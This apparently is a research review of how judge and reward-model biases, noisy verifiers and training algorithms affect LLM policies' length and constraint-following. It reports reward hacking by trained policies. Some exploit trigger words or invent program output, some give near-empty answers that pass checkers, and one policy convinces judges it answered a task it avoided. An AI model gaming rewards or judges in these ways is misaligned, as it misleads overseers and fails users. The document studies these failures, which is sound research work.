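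The policy began to exploit the bonus for particular words after about 116 training steps, the bonus for structure after 301 and the bonus for self-praise after 478. To explain these differences, the researchers looked at the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. Answers with the favoured words were slightly more likely than others to succeed, while answers with self-praise were much less likely to. As training makes good answers more common, features that tend to occur in them also become more common, which gives the bonus more examples to reinforce. Good answers are often longer, so a policy would probably start exploiting a length bias early.

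The experiment lacks a control that gives a bonus of the same size and frequency to answers at random. A random bonus would also make the score less accurate, and the policy might learn to follow constraints less well for that reason alone. If the random bonus did no harm, the features themselves would have to be responsible.

### Random and systematic errors in a checker

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, used random errors as a control in a simpler setting. They trained policies to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program gave a reward of 1 for the right result and 0 otherwise. Because the program could always identify the right result, they could add errors to the reward and still measure true accuracy.

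A *false positive* rewards a wrong answer, and a *false negative* rejects a right one. Random errors occur with a fixed probability, regardless of what the answer contains. Systematic errors depend on some feature of the answer, such as a particular word or the language it is written in, so a policy can learn to trigger or avoid them. The table shows the share of new problems that each policy solved in a single attempt after training.

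| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Accurate checker | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts wrong answers at random, half the time | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers at random, half the time | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that contain a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
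| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random false positives are the most useful comparison. When Qwen was trained with a checker that accepted a random half of all wrong answers, it solved only 3.4 percentage points fewer problems than with the accurate checker. When the checker instead accepted answers that contained "python", Qwen solved 85 points fewer. The random checker also lost a great deal of information, so lost information cannot explain the larger drop, which occurred because the policy had learned what the faulty checker rewarded.

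The plain judge in the checklist experiment may also have given partly arbitrary labels. The arithmetic results suggest that such labels alone don't necessarily do much damage. But the policies trained on arithmetic still had most of it to learn, whereas the policy in the checklist experiment already followed constraints fairly well, so it had a skill to lose.

Random errors are not always mild. When the checker randomly rejected half of OLMo's right answers, OLMo ended 13.5 points below its result with an accurate checker. Gupta and Joshi conclude in their survey that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a policy can exploit often stop or reverse it. They also note exceptions, including a study in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the questions had their rewards flipped. An experimenter therefore needs to run the random control with the same policy rather than borrow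 the result from another study. A reward that is random for every answer is a separate control that checks the training algorithm.

One of the planted errors changed the form of the answers without stopping the policy from learning arithmetic. The checker rejected every right answer in English, and at first nearly all the right answers were in English. Qwen began to answer in Chinese and then learned the arithmetic, later than usual. OLMo instead added repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. A researcher who tracked only accuracy would have seen a delay and might have concluded that the error was harmless, but an answer in Chinese fails a user who wrote in English. Biases that affect constraint adherence could go unnoticed in the same way while scores for correctness or helpfulness rise.

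The two trigger words had different effects because the policies associated them with different behaviour. With "Certainly", a policy opened its answer with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly. Almost every answer soon earned the full reward, so learning stalled because good and bad answers scored the same. With "python", the policy wrote something like a computer program and made up the program's output.

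Egashira and colleagues tested this explanation with 51 three-word phrases, training one policy for each. Before training, they measured how often each phrase occurred and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Rewarding a phrase tended to ruin the policy when the phrase was common and occurred in worse answers. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of answers, and rewarding it led the policy to repeat the prompt instead of solving the problem. "Let me verify" appeared in similarly poor answers but in only 5.9% of all answers, and the policy learned arithmetic almost normally without exploiting it. The starting policy's habits also mattered for an instruction-tuned Qwen model, which never wrote "python" in training, so accepting the word had no effect.

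Two variants are relevant to overshoot. In one, the checker accepted wrong results on both sides of the true value, and in the other, on only one side. The one-sided checker rewarded fewer wrong answers but did more harm, especially to OLMo. The researchers suggest that it pushed the policy steadily towards overestimating or underestimating. A judge that accepts a 60-word answer when the limit is 50, but penalises an answer that seems too short, might push a policy past the limit in the same way, though nobody has tested this.

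In the other variant, the checker accepted any answer whose length fell within a chosen range. Policies had difficulty exploiting this, and the share of wrong answers that the checker accepted mostly stayed below 30%. It peaked at about 50% for wide ranges and ranges near 300 tokens, roughly the usual answer length under an accurate checker. However, landing in a narrow range is harder than writing more. Singhal and Xu's policies easily lengthened their answers when every additional word up to a target earned more reward.

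A planted error also has to be fairly reliable to have its full effect. When the "python" rule applied to only 80% of the answers containing the word, the policies no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, they no longer exploited it. Three repeated runs showed the same general patterns for the main error types, as did a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. This is better replication than in most experiments of this kind, but all the runs used one arithmetic task.

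### A stronger judge as the reference

Most requests to a language model have no single right answer that a program can check for. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore used a strong judge as a substitute for the right answer. They chose the standard that the training judges were supposed to learn so that they could see where training departed from it, but they did not plant a particular bias.

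The reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It scored a large set of answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its scores. These smaller judges supplied the rewards for training three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters. At intervals during training, both the smaller judge and the reference judge scored the policy's answers to 1,000 held-out prompts. If the smaller judge's scores rise while the reference judge's scores fall, training has probably reinforced something that only the smaller judge rewards.

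This happened with every smaller judge that didn't write out any reasoning before scoring. Most of the policies eventually reached the training judge's maximum score of 9, while the reference judge's scores rose at first and then fell sharply. Larger training judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented the fall.

There was little sign of this problem in tests before training, when the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the reference judge was 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When the researchers also gave this judge grading criteria that the reference judge had written for each prompt, agreement rose to 0.90, but the policy's reference scores still fell. This result makes it harder to generalise from the checklist judge's success in the earlier experiment, though the two experiments differed in many ways. For example, the checklist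 experiment used DPO on one batch of answers, which gives a policy far less opportunity to learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses than a long GRPO run does.

The results looked much better when the training judge reasoned before scoring and had learned from the reference judge's reasoning. With such judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the policies' scores rose under both the training judge and the reference judge. But one of the strongest policies had learned to avoid the task while convincing the judges that it had answered well. It did this consistently in the 100 examples the researchers inspected. Changing the reference judge's grading instructions did not solve the problem. The policy also did well on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge.

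The reference judge caught some of the training judge's errors but shared others. A gap between the two judges' scores was therefore good evidence of a problem, but agreement was poor evidence that the policy had improved, and the failure became clear only from reading the answers.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes training runs with a similar pair of judges and also acknowledges that the stronger one is not ground truth. It argues that a fixed bias in either judge can neither create nor remove a divergence between the two judges' curves, because it shifts that judge's whole curve by a constant. This is true if the bias adds the same amount to every answer. But a preference for a feature affects only the scores of answers that have it, so its effect on the curve can grow as training makes the feature more common.

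Suppose both judges add 1 point for every extra 100 words. If the policy's answers grow by 100 words and do not otherwise improve, both score curves rise by 1 point, and the unchanged gap between them doesn't reveal the shared bias. If only the reference judge penalizes long answers, the curves separate even though the training judge has no length bias. The reference judge doesn't help in either case, but a word count would.

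### What a planted bias cannot show about natural judges

None of these experiments included a planted preference for answers that break a stated limit, which is the preference that matters most here. The method of Zhang and colleagues could be adapted to plant one. Each added pair would contain two answers to a prompt with a word limit, one within the limit and one over it. One reward model would be trained on pairs in which the longer answer wins, a second on the same pairs with the winner chosen at random, and a third without these pairs. Researchers could then train a policy with each reward model and use a program to count violations of new limits. More violations with the first reward model than with the second would mean that the direction of the planted labels had caused the extra violations.

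Even a clear result would show only how a judge with a planted bias affects a policy, not whether the judges developers use have the same bias or have it as strongly. Natural judges vary a great deal even in their response to formatting. Zhang and colleagues tested seven and found that they preferred the bold version of an answer between 37.5% and 99.25% of the time. ArmoRM, one of the judges in the checklist experiment, chose bold text in 98% of pairs but lists in only 50.5%. A policy trained with a planted preference for lists would therefore be misleading about the effects of ArmoRM, though it would be a good guide to some of the other judges.

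For formats, at least, the planted strengths were realistic. When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback without deleting the formatted answers, it preferred bold text in 89% of pairs and lists in 92.5%, compared with 88% for bold text and 80% for lists under the strongest planted preferences. Other planted biases have no natural counterpart. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports that reward models trained on data with a planted preference for the word "AI" chose answers containing it in 62.6% to 96.8% of pairs. Four outside reward models preferred answers without the word, choosing those with it in only 12.9% to 30.3% of pairs.

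The strength of a bias in the judge also doesn't reliably predict its strength in the policy. In *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), researchers gave a reward model a preference for a certain kind of answer when the prompt included specially marked documents. After training, the policy showed only about 17% to 23% of that bias, which the paper attributes to the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. In the format experiment, by contrast, the share of answers with bold text grew from almost zero to more than a quarter. Different training settings can evidently weaken or amplify a preference of similar strength.

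Natural errors vary just as widely in their effects. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained to write code using rewards from unit tests that sometimes accepted wrong programs. The errors inflated its training reward but did not spread or reduce its accuracy on new problems. In another case, a language model judge wrongly rewarded phrases that merely introduce reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". The evidence in the survey is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model and most of the tasks were mathematical.

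To apply a planted result to a natural judge, researchers would have to measure the planted and natural biases on the same scale. They could plant preferences of several sizes, record the reward gap and the rise in violations for each, and measure the natural judge's reward gap on the same starting policy's answers. If planted gaps of 0.2 and 0.5 points raised violations by 4 and 11 percentage points, they could estimate a rise between those two for a natural gap of 0.3. The estimate would still assume the two judges differ only in the size of the gap. If the natural judge actually rewards information, a policy trained with it might become more informative within the limit instead of exceeding it.

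## Removing or reversing the bias and watching the violations

If a judge's bias causes constraint violations, a policy trained with a corrected judge should commit fewer of them. Rewarding the opposite of the bias should push the policy in the opposite direction. Both interventions start from preferences the judge already has, which avoids the question of whether a planted bias resembles a natural one. But they seldom change only the bias, and they can reduce violations that the bias did not cause.

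### Adding word limits to preference data

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* describes a direct repair for word limits. The researchers took their 3,200 OpenAssistant pairs and dropped those whose answers differed by fewer than ten words. From each remaining pair they made two new ones by adding a maximum word count to the prompt:

- The first limit is ten words above the length of the longer answer. Both answers comply, so the original label stands.
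- The second limit falls at a random point between the two lengths. Only the shorter answer complies, so it becomes the preferred one whatever the original label was.

Suppose annotators preferred a 120-word answer to a 38-word one. The long answer still wins under a 130-word limit, but the short one wins under a 70-word limit. The researchers made 5,954 such pairs and used DPO to train policies on the old and new pairs together. In effect, the repaired judge lets a stated limit override a preference for length.

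The researchers tested the policies on the 802 word-limited requests described earlier. They set each limit at the length of the shortest answer from three strong models of the time. The table shows how often each policy exceeded the limit.

| Model | Before this training | Ordinary DPO | DPO with word limits added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B, base | 62.6% | 65.8% | 7.1% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 28.2% | 15.1% | 2.7% |
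| Llama-3-8B, base | 71.6% | 58.1% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 7.0% | 7.1% | 3.1% |

The effect carried over to limits worded differently. IFEval has 22 prompts with a maximum word count, and the policy trained from the Llama-3-8B base model broke 63.6% of these limits after ordinary DPO and 16.7% after the repair. The repaired policy also broke fewer limits on the number of sentences, although its training data contained only word limits.

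The repair clearly works, but the table gives little evidence that the original labels caused the violations. Both base models broke most limits before any preference training. The two chat models, which already kept to limits fairly well, did not get worse after training on the same ordinary pairs.

For the base models, even the before-and-after comparison is incomplete. The researchers fine-tuned these models on the preferred answers before running DPO, but they do not report a violation rate between the two steps of the ordinary procedure. The first column therefore does not show the violation rate of the policy DPO started from, so the change due to DPO alone is unknown.

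### Less bias or more skill?

The researchers also tested the policies on the original requests, which had no limit in the prompt. They report a violation rate for these too, presumably measured against the same limits. Comparing the two rates shows how much a policy responds to a stated limit. The next table gives both rates for three policies trained from the Llama-2-70B base model. One of them was trained with a version of DPO that penalises length, on data with no word limits.

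| Training | Over the limit when unstated | Over the limit when stated |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 60.7% (mean 211 words) | 65.8% (216 words) |
| DPO with a length penalty | 48.6% (187 words) | 45.0% (178 words) |
| DPO with word limits added | 65.7% (220 words) | 7.1% (151 words) |

The first row shows almost pure constraint neglect, since stating the limit did not shorten the answers at all. The length penalty lowered the violation rate by about 21 points compared with ordinary DPO, but mostly by shortening every answer. With the limits cut to a tenth of their original size, the penalised policy broke nearly all of them, as did the ordinary DPO policy, while the policy trained with word limits broke fewer than 10%.

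The last row shows that, without a stated limit, the repaired policy wrote slightly longer answers than the ordinary one. The repair therefore taught the policy to respond to limits without reducing its general tendency to write long answers. Users want this behaviour, but it doesn't show that a preference for length had caused the policy to neglect limits.

The researchers also applied their method to minimum word counts, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct violated 3.2% of them, compared with 19.8% after ordinary DPO. A judge's preference for long answers is very unlikely to have caused answers that were too short. Since the method also reduces violations that the bias doesn't explain, its success with maximum limits is only weak evidence that the bias causes violations of those limits.

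Supervised fine-tuning on preferred answers to prompts with length limits was not enough to teach the policies to obey the limits. After this fine-tuning, but before DPO, the Llama-2-70B policy still broke 46.7% of the limits. The chat version broke 50.5%, more than before the fine-tuning. The policies seem to have needed examples of answers that lost because they were too long. These results narrow down what the repair taught, but they don't show whether the old labels had done any harm.

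### Comparing prompts instead of answers

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) repaired the reward model itself in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, presented at ICLR 2026. They first trained ordinary reward models on OpenAssistant pairs and checked how much the models' choices depended on the prompt. When they replaced every prompt with the words "empty prompt", the models still chose the same answer in 88–92% of pairs. With the real prompts, the models were right about 56–64% of the time, while always choosing the longer answer would have been right about 60% of the time.

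The researchers then gave the reward models pairs in which both answers suited the request but only one kept to a stated length limit. Accuracy was close to 50%. The reward models evidently responded to length but could not relate it to the limit. This figure alone does not show the direction of the error, because a judge that always picks the longer answer is wrong whenever the limit is a maximum and right whenever it is a minimum.

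The repair turns the usual comparison around. An ordinary reward model learns from two answers to one prompt. A *response-conditioned* reward model also learns from one answer paired with two prompts:

- For an answer that annotators preferred, the original prompt should give a higher score than the same prompt with a limit that the answer breaks.
- For an answer that they rejected, the prompt with a limit that the answer meets should give a higher score than the original prompt.

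If x is the preferred prompt, x′ the other one and y the answer, the model predicts the preference with probability

e^r(x, y) / (e^r(x, y) + e^r(x′, y)).

This is the standard formula with the roles of prompt and answer exchanged. Because the same answer appears on both sides, the reward model cannot use its length to tell which side should win and has to use the prompt to lower this loss. When Cai and colleagues trained the model with only the first kind of comparison, it learned to give lower scores whenever a prompt contained a limit, even if the answer met it, and accuracy on limits stayed near 50%. The second kind of comparison prevents this shortcut.

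To test quality judgments, Cai and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite test pairs in two versions, one where the better answer was longer and one where it was shorter. Standard reward models chose the better answer 54–61% of the time, and the repaired ones 70–73%. They then used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with each kind of 7-billion-parameter reward model. On ordinary requests, mean answer length was 597 with the standard reward model and 277 with the repaired one. The trained policy beat its starting policy in 40% of comparisons with the standard reward model and 49% with the repaired one.

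They also report better adherence to length limits, but the PPO comparison covers only quality and length on requests without limits. In that comparison, repairing the judge changed the policy's default length, as balancing the preference data did in the older experiments. This doesn't establish that the policy would also obey a limit, because the length penalty on Llama-2-70B demonstrated that default length and adherence to limits are separate questions.

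The repair method also affects quality. Cai and colleagues extended the Meta method to include minimum as well as maximum length limits, and this lowered the quality of DPO policies for three of four models. They argue that a judge trained on such pairs learns the length rule too well, at the expense of the content. The Meta researchers found little or no loss of quality with their version.

### Separating practice from the judge

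Both repairs add prompts with limits to the data. If DPO trains the policy directly on these prompts, a drop in violations could come from the training on limits or from the better judge's labels. Researchers can separate the two by training one policy with the original reward model and another with the repaired one, both on the original prompts, and then counting violations of new limits. Neither policy would have trained on the added prompts, so a difference between them would come from the reward models.

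If the training prompts need to contain limits, a fuller control could work as follows:

1. Teach the starting policy to keep to limits most of the time, for instance with a program's verdicts as the reward.
2. Sample several answers to each of a new set of prompts with limits.
3. Train separate copies of the policy on the same pairs of answers, with labels from the old judge, the repaired judge or a coin flip.
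4. Count violations of maximum and minimum limits with a program.

The coin-flip run helps explain the gap between the other two runs. The old judge's preferences could have increased violations, the repaired judge's could have reduced them, or both. If violations end at 20% with the old judge, 10% with the coin flip and 4% with the repaired judge, both effects are present. If they end at 10% with both the old judge and the coin flip, and are still lower with the repaired judge, the repair helped but the old judge's preferences had not caused the violations.

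Counting violations of the two kinds of limit separately provides another check, because a policy that is bad at judging length, rather than biased towards it, should break both kinds more often.

### Rewarding only the constraints

An experiment can also do the reverse and reward only constraint satisfaction. Yoon and colleagues ran a test of this kind in their work on near-empty answers. They used GRPO with 95,373 prompts, each containing one to five constraints, and rewarded each answer by the share of constraints it passed. The results for the smallest policy, Qwen3-1.7B, also include an attempt to protect quality.

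| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Quality (1–10) | Mean length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Constraints only | 41.4 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Constraints plus a bonus for likely text | 36.8 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| Constraints plus a capped bonus | 28.8 | 4.01 | 550 |

Changing what the judge rewards substantially improved constraint adherence, as expected, and made answers much shorter. Across the five model configurations, word-level constraints had the largest gain in adherence and the largest loss of quality, along with a marked drop in length. The policies had struggled most with these constraints before training. Word limits belong to a separate category, counting constraints, so this result does not apply directly to them.

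Quality fell by an average of 1.26 points even on prompts where the policy passed the check both before and after training. The difficulty of combining the constraints with a good answer doesn't explain this drop, because the policy had already met those constraints with better answers. The reward gave no credit for a better answer, so training did nothing to preserve that quality. On prompts where the policy went from failing to passing, quality fell by 2.05 points.

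The two bonuses are intended as repairs. Both are based on how likely an answer is under the starting policy given the request alone, on the theory that a bare list of required words is an unlikely reply. Rewarding this likelihood without a cap led to long, repetitive text, which is very predictable. The capped version adds a fixed bonus only if the likelihood falls between those of the starting policy's own answers with and without the constraints. It kept quality at its original level but lost much of the gain in adherence.

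In *LIFT*, a study from AI21 Labs, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) saw a similar collapse when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, a public set of prompts with checkable constraints. The model's median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps and to 18 after 390. By then, some answers contained little more than the required words or empty section headers. Such answers would satisfy almost any maximum word limit.

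Their alternative uses prompts for documents with several sections and attaches each constraint to one section. A language model also checks whether the section contains the required content. This check and the other section-level requirements make up 90% of the reward. Training with this reward did not shrink the answers in the same way. It slightly raised scores on two outside benchmarks where IFTrain had lowered them, but it gained less than one point on IFBench, where IFTrain gained 16.

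The two training sets differ in format and topic as well as in reward. Goldstein and colleagues therefore also trained on a version without sections, whose prompts look much more like IFTrain's. They again saw no collapse, but the topics still differed. Training on identical prompts with the content checks switched off would settle whether those checks prevented collapse.

These experiments show that a judge can affect how well a policy follows constraints. However, here too the policies trained on prompts with constraints, and nobody knows how much of their original failure came from an earlier judge. A closer test would keep the prompts of an ordinary training run and reverse only the judge's length preference. If that preference had made responses too long, reversing it should reduce violations of maximum limits and increase violations of minimum ones.

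### When a repair moves the bias elsewhere

Even a repair that changes only the judge can have unintended effects. The length penalty that Lamparth and colleagues tested made answers shorter but also more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. The policy's stated confidence also predicted less reliably whether it was right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and a multiple-choice benchmark would have considered the penalty a success.

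A reward model usually rewards several features, which tend to occur together or exclude each other. Removing its preference for one feature does not reduce the pressure to score highly, so training may push the language model harder toward another, an effect called *reward bias substitution*.

A small invented example shows how this happens. A judge adds 1 point for a long answer and 1 point for confident wording, and the repair removes the point for length. The table gives the ideal result of training two starting policies at β = 1, calculated with the earlier formula.

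| Starting policy | After training with the original judge | After training with the repaired judge |
|---|---|---|
| Half long and half short, all hedged | 73% long, none confident | 50% long, none confident |
| Half long and hedged, half short and confident | 50% long, 50% confident | 27% long, 73% confident |

The repair lowers the share of long answers by 23 percentage points in both policies. Nothing else changes in the first policy. In the second, the point for length had been cancelling out the point for confidence, so removing it shifts the policy toward confident answers. If confident answers are more often wrong, the repair has made the second policy worse.

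### Why a fixed test set misses the difference

Developers normally check a repaired reward model on a fixed set of prompts and answers. The example has only one repaired judge, so any such test gives a single result. But the outcome of training depends on which answers the starting policy tends to write, and a fixed test set contains no information about that.

Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They hold the reward model, the repair, the test set and the true quality of every answer fixed, and construct four starting policies. With the first, quality improves and no other unwanted feature changes. With the second, quality improves but another unwanted feature also changes. With the third, one unwanted feature replaces another and quality doesn't improve. With the fourth, quality gets worse because the repair overcorrects. Every score computed on the test set is the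 same in all four cases, even one that uses the true quality of the answers.

The theorem proves that such cases exist, not that they are common. But the researchers found practical examples when they re-tested two published length repairs on five reward models, using best-of-N selection. One repair estimates how scores rise with length and subtracts the trend. Across all answers to the AlpacaEval prompts, it cut the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, it made the four newer reward models favour short answers, and for three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one. The correlation within a prompt is the relevant one, because selection and training compare answers to the same prompt.

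The other repair, by Fein and colleagues, removes a direction that represents length from the reward model's activations. It had closed the gap on their original test without lowering accuracy. In the new test, it still improved results for four of the five reward models.

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published repairs, and none reported enough to rule out substitution. Twelve showed that a trained policy or selected answers had improved but did not measure a stated set of other features. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2026) is typical in reporting lower verbosity and a better length-controlled win rate. These results show that the repair reduced the bias it targeted and that a judge preferred the answers, but not whether the policy became more confident or more flattering.

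If removing one bias lets another take effect, researchers can draw the wrong causal conclusion in either direction. Suppose they remove a judge's preference for length and the policy breaks as many word limits as before. The preference may still have caused the original violations. If the judge also favours lists, the repaired judge may reward extra list items, which push answers over the limit. Conversely, violations may fall because the repaired judge now favours very short answers, even if the original preference for length had done little harm.

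To detect substitution, researchers have to examine answers from policies trained with the original judge and from policies trained with the repaired one. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two starting policies and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness. A study of word limits should also count broken minimums and violations of constraints unrelated to length. Even then, researchers can rule out substitution only for the features they measured.

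## Same judge, different training algorithm

Repairing a judge tests whether violations depend on the judge. The reverse experiment keeps the judge and changes the training algorithm. If violations change, they also depend on the algorithm.

In *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026) compared their new update rule, CFPO, with RLOO to show that CFPO makes training more stable. The two runs differed only in the update rule. Both started from the same supervised fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and used the same reward model, prompts and default settings from OpenRLHF, an open-source training library.

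In both runs, the policy writes two answers to each prompt, and each answer's *advantage* A is its score minus the other's. Training makes the tokens of the better answer more likely and those of the worse one less likely. The rules differ in how they limit each change. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. The usual rule, clipping, pushes a token of the better answer at full strength until ρ reaches a limit, such as 1.2, and then stops. CFPO instead maximises

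ρA − |A| × (ρ − 1)² / (2ε),

where ε is 0.2 for the same limit. When A = 1, the push is 1 − (ρ − 1)/ε. It falls to half strength at ρ = 1.1 and to zero at 1.2, and beyond that it pulls the token back. CFPO is therefore the gentler rule.

| Policy | IFEval | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval win rate | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Average of six other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 59.6 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 60.3 |
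| RLOO | 47.0 | 21.8 | 18.2 | 7.3 | 53.1 |
| RLOO, no KL penalty | 44.1 | 22.1 | 16.4 | 8.2 | 50.5 |
| CFPO | 55.6 | 20.1 | 17.1 | 11.3 | 57.7 |
| CFPO, no KL penalty | 54.2 | 22.5 | 16.1 | 11.6 | 57.2 |

RLOO lowered the IFEval score by 12.6 points, and CFPO lowered it by 4.0. Both runs used the same reward model, so it cannot explain the difference. Removing the KL penalty changed little, probably because its coefficient was only 0.0001.

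### Less pressure or less damage?

The reward model may still have caused both falls. Suppose it scores every violating answer higher than every complying one by the same amount. Ideal training then multiplies the odds of a violation by e^(β × reward gap), where β is how strongly training optimizes the reward. RLOO multiplied the odds of failing an IFEval check by 1.66 and CFPO by 1.18. A single reward gap would produce both results if β were about a third as large for CFPO as for RLOO. The calculation is rough because the formula applies to each prompt separately, but it shows that a difference between algorithms is compatible with a biased judge.

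If CFPO simply applied less pressure, it should also have gained less reward. Çağatan and colleagues plot reward during training but give no final values. RLOO's reward rose quickly and levelled off, while CFPO's rose more steadily. RLOO's answers grew longer, and CFPO's stayed about the same length. The KL curves measure the distance between successive versions of the policy, so they do not show how far each policy ended up from its starting point.

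The outside benchmarks suggest that CFPO was not merely undertrained. Its Arena-Hard score and raw AlpacaEval win rate were close to RLOO's, although a GPT model judged both and may score answers differently from the reward model. Correcting for length lowered CFPO's win rate from 17.1 to 11.3 but raised the starting policy's, so CFPO's answers to these prompts probably got longer too, though less so than RLOO's.

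General loss of skill is another possible explanation. RLOO lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of picking the sensible ending to a short passage, from 58.4% to 43.5%. CFPO lowered it only to 54.2%. The test has no word limits or format rules to break, so a preference for violations does not obviously explain the drop. However, scores on school maths problems rose under both algorithms.

Another experiment in the same study shows that the training algorithm can severely degrade a policy even when the reward depends on correct answers to maths problems. After GRPO training that reused each batch of answers eight times, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 76.4% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. With sixteen reuses, it scored 8.0%. When trained using CFPO with sixteen reuses, it still scored 75.8%.

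A gentler algorithm can also teach less of what the developers want. When Çağatan and colleagues trained the base version of the same model on maths with two reuses, CFPO scored 59.6% on the school maths problems, 10.3 percentage points below GRPO's 69.9%. They attribute the gap to weaker instruction following, because the CFPO policies more often left answers incomplete or wrote them in the wrong language.

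Comparing policies at the same reward would help separate these explanations. Researchers could save each policy whenever its mean reward passes a set value, then count its constraint violations. If RLOO and CFPO policies with equal reward broke the same number of constraints, CFPO would just be slower to reach the same behaviour. If the RLOO policies broke more, the update rule would be causing additional violations.

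### How a loss function can favour long answers

A training algorithm can also change answer length when the judge has no preference about it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traced one such effect to GRPO, which gives every token in an answer the same advantage and then divides by the answer's length. The table shows the resulting push on each token of two wrong answers that received the same score.

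| Wrong answer | Advantage | Push per token, divided by length | Push per token, divided by a constant 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | −1 | −0.0100 | −0.001 |
| 400 tokens | −1 | −0.0025 | −0.001 |

Dividing by length means each token in the longer answer gets only a quarter of the penalty. When the answers are right, the advantage is positive, and the shorter answer is reinforced more strongly. The policy therefore tends to make its wrong answers longer and its right answers shorter.

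Liu and colleagues tested a version without this division, called Dr. GRPO, on Qwen2.5-1.5B. A program gave 1 point for a correct maths answer and 0 otherwise. At first, answers grew longer under both algorithms as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the improvement slowed. Dr. GRPO limited this growth, and its wrong answers on the test benchmarks were much shorter. The program did not score length, so the loss function must have caused the difference. But Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation of the scores, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of dividing by length.

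Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five public PPO implementations they examined, including OpenRLHF's, although the standard PPO formula does not contain it. Two studies that both report using PPO may therefore have used different losses. CFPO keeps the division, so the division does not explain CFPO's advantage over RLOO.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) provides further evidence that wrong answers drive the growth in output length. In its experiments, a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both right and wrong answers than when it used only right ones.

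### Training with a constant reward

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) removed the judge's influence more completely in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*. They used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four maths problems that it could never solve, so every answer received a score of −0.5. This uniform score could not favour long answers, but the answers still grew longer as the loss fell.

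Their explanation starts from how PPO spreads the final reward over the tokens. Moving back from the end of the answer, each token receives a fraction λ of the share that the next one gets. With the common setting λ = 0.95, these shares add up to about 20 times the final reward, however long the answer is. PPO then averages over all T tokens, so the penalty contributes roughly

20 × 0.5 / T

to the loss. This is 0.01 for a 1,000-token answer and 0.0025 for a 4,000-token one.

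The calculation assumes that PPO's value network, which predicts the reward, has not learned to predict −0.5. If it had, there would be no prediction error to spread over the tokens, and the effect would disappear. A smaller loss for longer answers also does not by itself prove that the updates make the policy write longer answers, though the observed growth in length is consistent with that.

On unsolvable problems, PPO lengthened the policy's answers, but under GRPO they soon shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Neither run gave the policy any information about which answers were better. GRPO compares answers within a group, so identical scores give every answer an advantage of zero and leave only the KL penalty. On problems that the model could sometimes solve, both algorithms shortened answers as accuracy rose.

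Fatemi and colleagues dispute the explanation that Liu and colleagues give for GRPO. They point out that a longer answer has a larger divisor but also more tokens to add up. They instead emphasise the token that ends the answer. When an answer has a negative advantage, training makes the policy less likely to stop where it did, and so more likely to continue. Removing the division by length would not remove this effect.

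These results matter for reward models because the zero point of their scores is arbitrary. Subtracting 5 from every score doesn't change how answers rank, but under PPO it might make answers longer, at least until the value network adjusts. A run with shifted scores would be an easy way to test this.

### The opposite remedy

Dividing by length can also limit length growth. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, trained a one-trillion-parameter model on reasoning problems. In the first stage, they left out the division so that long correct answers would have more influence. Without the division, a correct answer of 400 tokens has four times the total weight of a correct answer of 100. The model's reasoning became longer and more repetitive. They shortened it with supervised training, then restored the division to keep it from growing without limit.

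The two diagnoses are compatible. Without the division, long answers count for more whether they are right or wrong, which favours length if most of them are right and discourages it if most are wrong. The right fix therefore depends on the policy and the problems. Tang and colleagues also removed the KL penalty in the later stage, so the two stages are not a controlled comparison.

They did compare four algorithms under identical settings on a smaller model. Answer length grew faster under CISPO and DAPO than under GRPO, and grew little under GSPO. But CISPO and DAPO also gained reward faster, so this comparison has the same problem as the one between RLOO and CFPO. The reward also affected length. One version of the rule for checking answer format led to uncontrolled growth without better scores, while another made the model stop properly.

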